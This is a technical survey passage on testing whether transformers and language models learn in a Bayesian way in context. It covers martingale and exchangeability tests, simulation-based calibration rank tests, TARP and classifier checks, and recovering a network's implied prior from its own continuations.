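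Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Failures on short continuations support this better than failures on long ones. Falck and colleagues note that a model may occasionally lose track of the task, and that this risk accumulates over a long continuation. If the chance is 1% at each step, about 63% of continuations go wrong within 100 steps, even if the model updates correctly the rest of the time.

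The test shows that the models did not treat the data as exchangeable even though they were prompted to, but it doesn't measure their Bayes gap, which is how far they were from optimal on their own training distribution. They learned from text, where order nearly always matters, and an ideal model of text might also predict that the pattern in a written list of coin flips will change as the list goes on.

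### Later tests and a reply

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on multiple-choice questions. They asked each model the same question many times, adding each answer to the prompt, and read the probabilities of all the options directly from the model. In their main example, the average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Starting the series with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift, and so did fine-tuning the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

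Kim and colleagues acknowledge that settling is a weaker condition than the martingale property. The optimal mess3 predictor's forecasts also settle, at 1/3. The stable probabilities were not necessarily better. In a commonsense test, Llama's long series led to the right answer on 50% of the questions without the five starting answers and 78% with them. Accuracy was also 78% when the researchers asked just once.

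*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same principle to reasoning in words. A model's belief before it reasons should not predict whether the reasoning will raise or lower that belief. If models that initially lean towards a claim usually end up more convinced, they should have been more convinced from the start, or their reasoning is biased. The score measures how predictable these changes in belief are, when a model reasons alone and when it debates a copy of itself.

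Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability but ask what the violations cost. Let $q_g$ be the forecast when the examples come in order $g$, $\bar q$ the average forecast over orders, and $b$ the Bayesian forecast, which is the same for every order. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[D(b\,\|\,q_g)\big] = D(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0.$$

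$J$ is the extra loss from using a single order instead of averaging the forecasts over all orders. It is small if the forecasts hardly depend on the order.

Shuffling the examples in a prompt can prove that a network has a Bayes gap, just as disagreement between two networks can. If two equally likely orders produce forecasts of 0.55 and 0.65, the average loss is at least 0.0076 bits above the optimum, whatever the correct forecast is. Shuffling cannot detect errors that are the same for every order.

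Chlon and colleagues measured the actual gap on problems with a known solution. After 256 coin flips, with 1% uniform guessing mixed into the forecasts, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits more per flip than the Bayesian predictor, and Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.011 more. The researchers consider this competitive with Bayes. The losses are small in absolute terms, but they are several times the Bayesian predictor's own regret at that point, which is about 0.003 bits and comes from not knowing the coin's exact bias.

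Researchers have also tested TabPFN, a transformer meta-trained on simulated tables that predicts missing entries in real ones. According to *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, one group found that it fails the martingale property. Another found that it violates a weaker condition, which only requires the drift to shrink toward zero. Even so, the uncertainty ranges derived from its continuations contained the true values about as often as they should. A third group tested whether the total drift stays finite, but the test required so many continuations that the result was inconclusive.

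### Ranks among posterior draws

All of these tests check whether a network's outputs are consistent with one another. Simulation-based calibration also uses the task distribution. It is well suited to meta-learning because the training program already produces the samples of tasks and data it needs. The network must also be able to produce samples from its posterior over tasks, as networks trained for scientific inference usually do.

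Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, describe the method. For the uniform mint, one draws a bias $\theta'$, flips that coin a few times, and gives the network the flips. The network returns, say, nine guesses at the bias, drawn from its posterior. The test statistic is the rank of the true bias among the guesses, or equivalently the share of guesses below it:

$$u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\big[\theta''_s < \theta'\big],$$

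where $S$ is the number of guesses. If the posterior is right, the true bias and the nine guesses are, given the flips, ten independent draws from the same distribution. The true bias is then equally likely to come lowest, highest or anywhere in between, so over many repetitions each of the ten ranks should occur a tenth of the time.

The pattern of ranks also helps diagnose the fault. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls outside the range of the guesses too often, so the extreme ranks become too common. If the posteriors are too wide, the middle ranks become too common. If the guesses are generally too low, the true value tends to rank too high.

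In *BayesFlow 2*, Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) note that the test usually requires hundreds of simulated datasets. Running it is slow for methods that start afresh on each dataset, but takes almost no time with a trained network. They also stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient.

A network that ignores the flips and returns draws from the prior also passes this check. The true bias comes from the prior too, so it and the nine guesses are ten draws from the same distribution, and all ranks are equally common.

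Säilynoja and colleagues recommend a remedy from earlier work: rank how well each value explains the data instead of ranking the values themselves. A network that returns the prior then fails after a single coin flip. If the flip was heads, a coin explains it better the higher its bias. The true coin tends to have a high bias, because such coins produce more heads, so it explains the flip better than a random draw from the prior two times in three, instead of the expected half. The same happens with tails, except that low biases explain the flip better. This version requires a formula for the probability of the data given the task, which many scientific simulators lack.

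### Extensions of the rank test

Ranks over the whole task distribution can also look right because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Posterior SBC* proposes a version of the check for the observed data. The check draws the true values from the network's own posterior given those data. For each value, it simulates additional data, gives the network the old and new data together, and ranks the value among the resulting guesses.

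Säilynoja and colleagues tried this with a conventional sampler on a model of 50 groups of five measurements, written in two mathematically equivalent forms. The ordinary test found no fault in either form with 500 simulated datasets, but the new version showed that each was unreliable for one of two particular datasets. For a model of hare and lynx populations, the ordinary test suggested a problem, but the new version found none around the real historical data. The problems came from simulated populations unlike anything in the records.

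In the new version, the true values come from the network's own posterior, so a network that applies Bayes' rule perfectly to the wrong prior still passes. This limitation matters for meta-learning. The memorising predictor, for instance, would pass even on a task it had never seen. The ordinary test can catch a wrong prior because its true values come from the real task distribution.

Two further tests help when there are several unknowns. *GenSBI* (Amerio, 2026) describes a software library that includes both alongside the rank test. One is random-point coverage (TARP), which picks a random point in the space of possible tasks and counts how many of the network's guesses lie closer to it than the true value does. If the posterior is right, every count is equally likely. Suppose two unknowns are always equal, but a network guesses them independently, each with the right spread. Ranking one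 unknown at a time misses this error, but TARP can detect it because distances in the plane depend on both unknowns. A network that returns the prior passes TARP if the random points are independent of the data, but can fail if the points depend on the data.

The other test trains a classifier to distinguish true pairs of task and data from pairs in which the task is sampled from the network's posterior. If that posterior is right, no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy on average. If the network just returns the prior after one coin flip, the best classifier reaches 62.5%, because high biases occur with heads more often in the true pairs. The local version, LC2ST, examines the classifier's output at the dataset of interest.

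| Test | Especially good at detecting | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks over the task distribution | Wrong priors, and posteriors that are generally too narrow, wide or shifted | Errors that cancel, or a network that ignores the data |
| Ranks given the data in hand | Errors near those data | A wrong prior that the network applies consistently |
| Random-point coverage | Wrong relations between unknowns | A network that ignores the data, if the points do too |
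| Classifier | Any difference the classifier can learn | Differences it fails to learn |

A network can pass several of these tests and still be unreliable on real data. Zelmer, Bulbul and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Cluster Cosmology with Set-Based Neural Network Architectures*, trained a network to infer eleven parameters, including the density of matter in the universe, from simulated catalogues of galaxy clusters. The network passed both the rank test and the random-point coverage test, but these results apply only to catalogues like the simulated ones. Kühmichel and colleagues warn that a network's output may no longer match any coherent Bayesian update if real data differ too much from the simulations.

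### Consistent but wrong

The simplest counterexample is a network that forecasts 1/2 for every flip from the uniform mint. Its forecasts don't depend on order and never drift. They are also calibrated on average, since half of all flips from this mint are heads. Yet the network loses 1 bit per flip, while someone who knew each coin's bias would lose only

$$\int_0^1 \big[-\theta\log_2\theta - (1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)\big]\,d\theta = \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}.$$

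Laplace's rule approaches this lower figure as the number of flips grows, but the constant forecast never improves. The constant forecast is Bayes-optimal when every coin is fair, so it has every property that all Bayesian learners share.

The frequency rule from the first section can do even worse if it forecasts 1/2 for the first flip and the observed frequency after that. When it generates its own continuation of heads, heads, tails, its forecast rises from 2/3 to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and falls to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so the average stays at 2/3. It also passes the order test, because it gives every sequence that contains both heads and tails a probability of zero. The rule is optimal for a mint that makes only two-headed and two-tailed coins, but its expected loss on the uniform mint is infinite.

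Calibration is a stronger test when researchers check it separately for different kinds of history. After three heads in a row, 80% of the next flips from the uniform mint are heads, so the constant forecast of 1/2 is wrong there. A forecaster that is calibrated after every history must be Bayes-optimal, because the frequency of heads after a history is the optimal forecast. But there are too many histories to check each one, so researchers have to choose a few groups of them and can miss a fault within a group.

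### Recovering the prior a network acts on

Both counterexamples are perfect Bayesian learners with the wrong prior, so it would help to see the prior. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* recovers it with a method called predictive Monte Carlo, which needs only the network's own continuations. For coins, it works like this:

1. Give the network some flips, or an empty prompt.
2. Let it generate several hundred more, feeding each one back.
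3. Record the share of heads in the completed sequence.
4. Repeat many times and plot the recorded shares.

In a long sequence, the share of heads is close to the bias of the coin that the network is in effect simulating. The plot of these shares therefore approximates the network's prior when the prompt is empty, and its posterior when the prompt contains flips. Other tasks use a different calculation in place of the share of heads, such as a least-squares fit to the completed sequence in regression.

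The paper tested this on a two-layer transformer trained on the uniform mint, using 1,000 continuations of 450 flips. With an empty prompt, the recovered biases were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. With a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros, they closely followed the exact posterior. The paper also tested prompts from coins with other biases.

The constant forecast's continuations would all contain about 50% heads, so the recovered prior would be a narrow peak at 1/2. The frequency rule would give two peaks, at 0 and 1. Anyone who can sample tasks from the mint would see at once that neither prior matches the mint's actual distribution.

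Comparing single forecasts can't distinguish such cases. Before the first flip, Laplace's rule and both counterexamples forecast 1/2. The paper gives a similar regression example, with two unknown coefficients and one observation showing that they add up to about 1. A normal prior gives a posterior with one peak at (0.5, 0.5). A prior that expects some coefficients to be zero gives two peaks, near (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both posteriors have the same mean, so their average predictions agree for every new input. But for the input (1, −1), the first posterior predicts values around 0, while the second predicts values well above or well below 0.

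This difference mattered when the paper compared networks trained on different numbers of tasks. For urn draws, with 16 per prompt, the recovered posteriors showed the shift from the memorising to the generalising predictor as the number of tasks grew, but comparing forecasts on the same prompts did not reveal it.

If a network's forecasts were exactly exchangeable at every length and its recovered prior exactly matched the task distribution, the network would be Bayes-optimal by de Finetti's theorem. This would prove optimality without a reference solution, but real tests can only check these conditions approximately. For example, 1,000 continuations will usually include none from a task with a prior probability of one in 10,000.

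The method also assumes that the network's forecasts converge along each continuation and that its later output behaves more and more like an exchangeable sequence, which are the properties the martingale tests are meant to check. Otherwise the recorded shares only summarise what the network generates and are not a posterior. (For Markov chains, the corresponding condition is that only the first symbol and the counts of each transition matter, and that every symbol keeps recurring.) The paper did not verify these conditions for its networks. Where the result matches a known posterior, the match is good evidence that the method worked. But for a regression network trained on eight tasks and given an unfamiliar one, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorising nor the generalising predictor. Either the network had a different posterior or the method's assumptions had failed, and the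 paper's results do not show which.

### When small errors feed on themselves

A network that uses its own output as input can also turn a tiny average error into a large one. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a method that infers many unknowns by updating them in turn. A network draws new values for some unknowns given the current values of the others, a conventional sampler then updates those others, and the cycle repeats. If every update were exact, the values would eventually follow the correct joint posterior.

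Let $D$ be the network's divergence per cycle from the exact updates, averaged over the correct posterior and measured with natural logarithms. If the process starts from the correct posterior, then after $t$ cycles no probability is wrong by more than $\sqrt{tD/2}$. This bound grows with $t$, and Stevenson and colleagues show that for any $D$ above zero, the long-run distribution can be almost entirely wrong.

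Suppose one of the unknowns takes a certain unusual value once in a million cycles. The network should then choose ordinary values for the others, but it almost always chooses values that bring the unusual one back, and the process takes a billion cycles on average to escape. The network's average error is only about 0.00003 bits, because the correct posterior gives the unusual value so little weight. But in the long run the process spends 99.9% of its time at that value. A test of the network's own updates on typical inputs would find almost nothing wrong, so the checks have to cover the output of the whole procedure.

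In this example, a run of 10,000 cycles has only about a 1% chance of reaching the trap. Stevenson and colleagues also found such errors less worrying in practice. They applied the method to the mathematics scores of 256,416 pupils in 54 countries, with 21,757 unknowns, and compared it with a sampler that makes every update exactly. A classifier given the nine quantities that describe the whole population barely distinguished the two sets of samples, with 50.8% accuracy. Its accuracy rose to 76.4% when it also received the values for every school and country.
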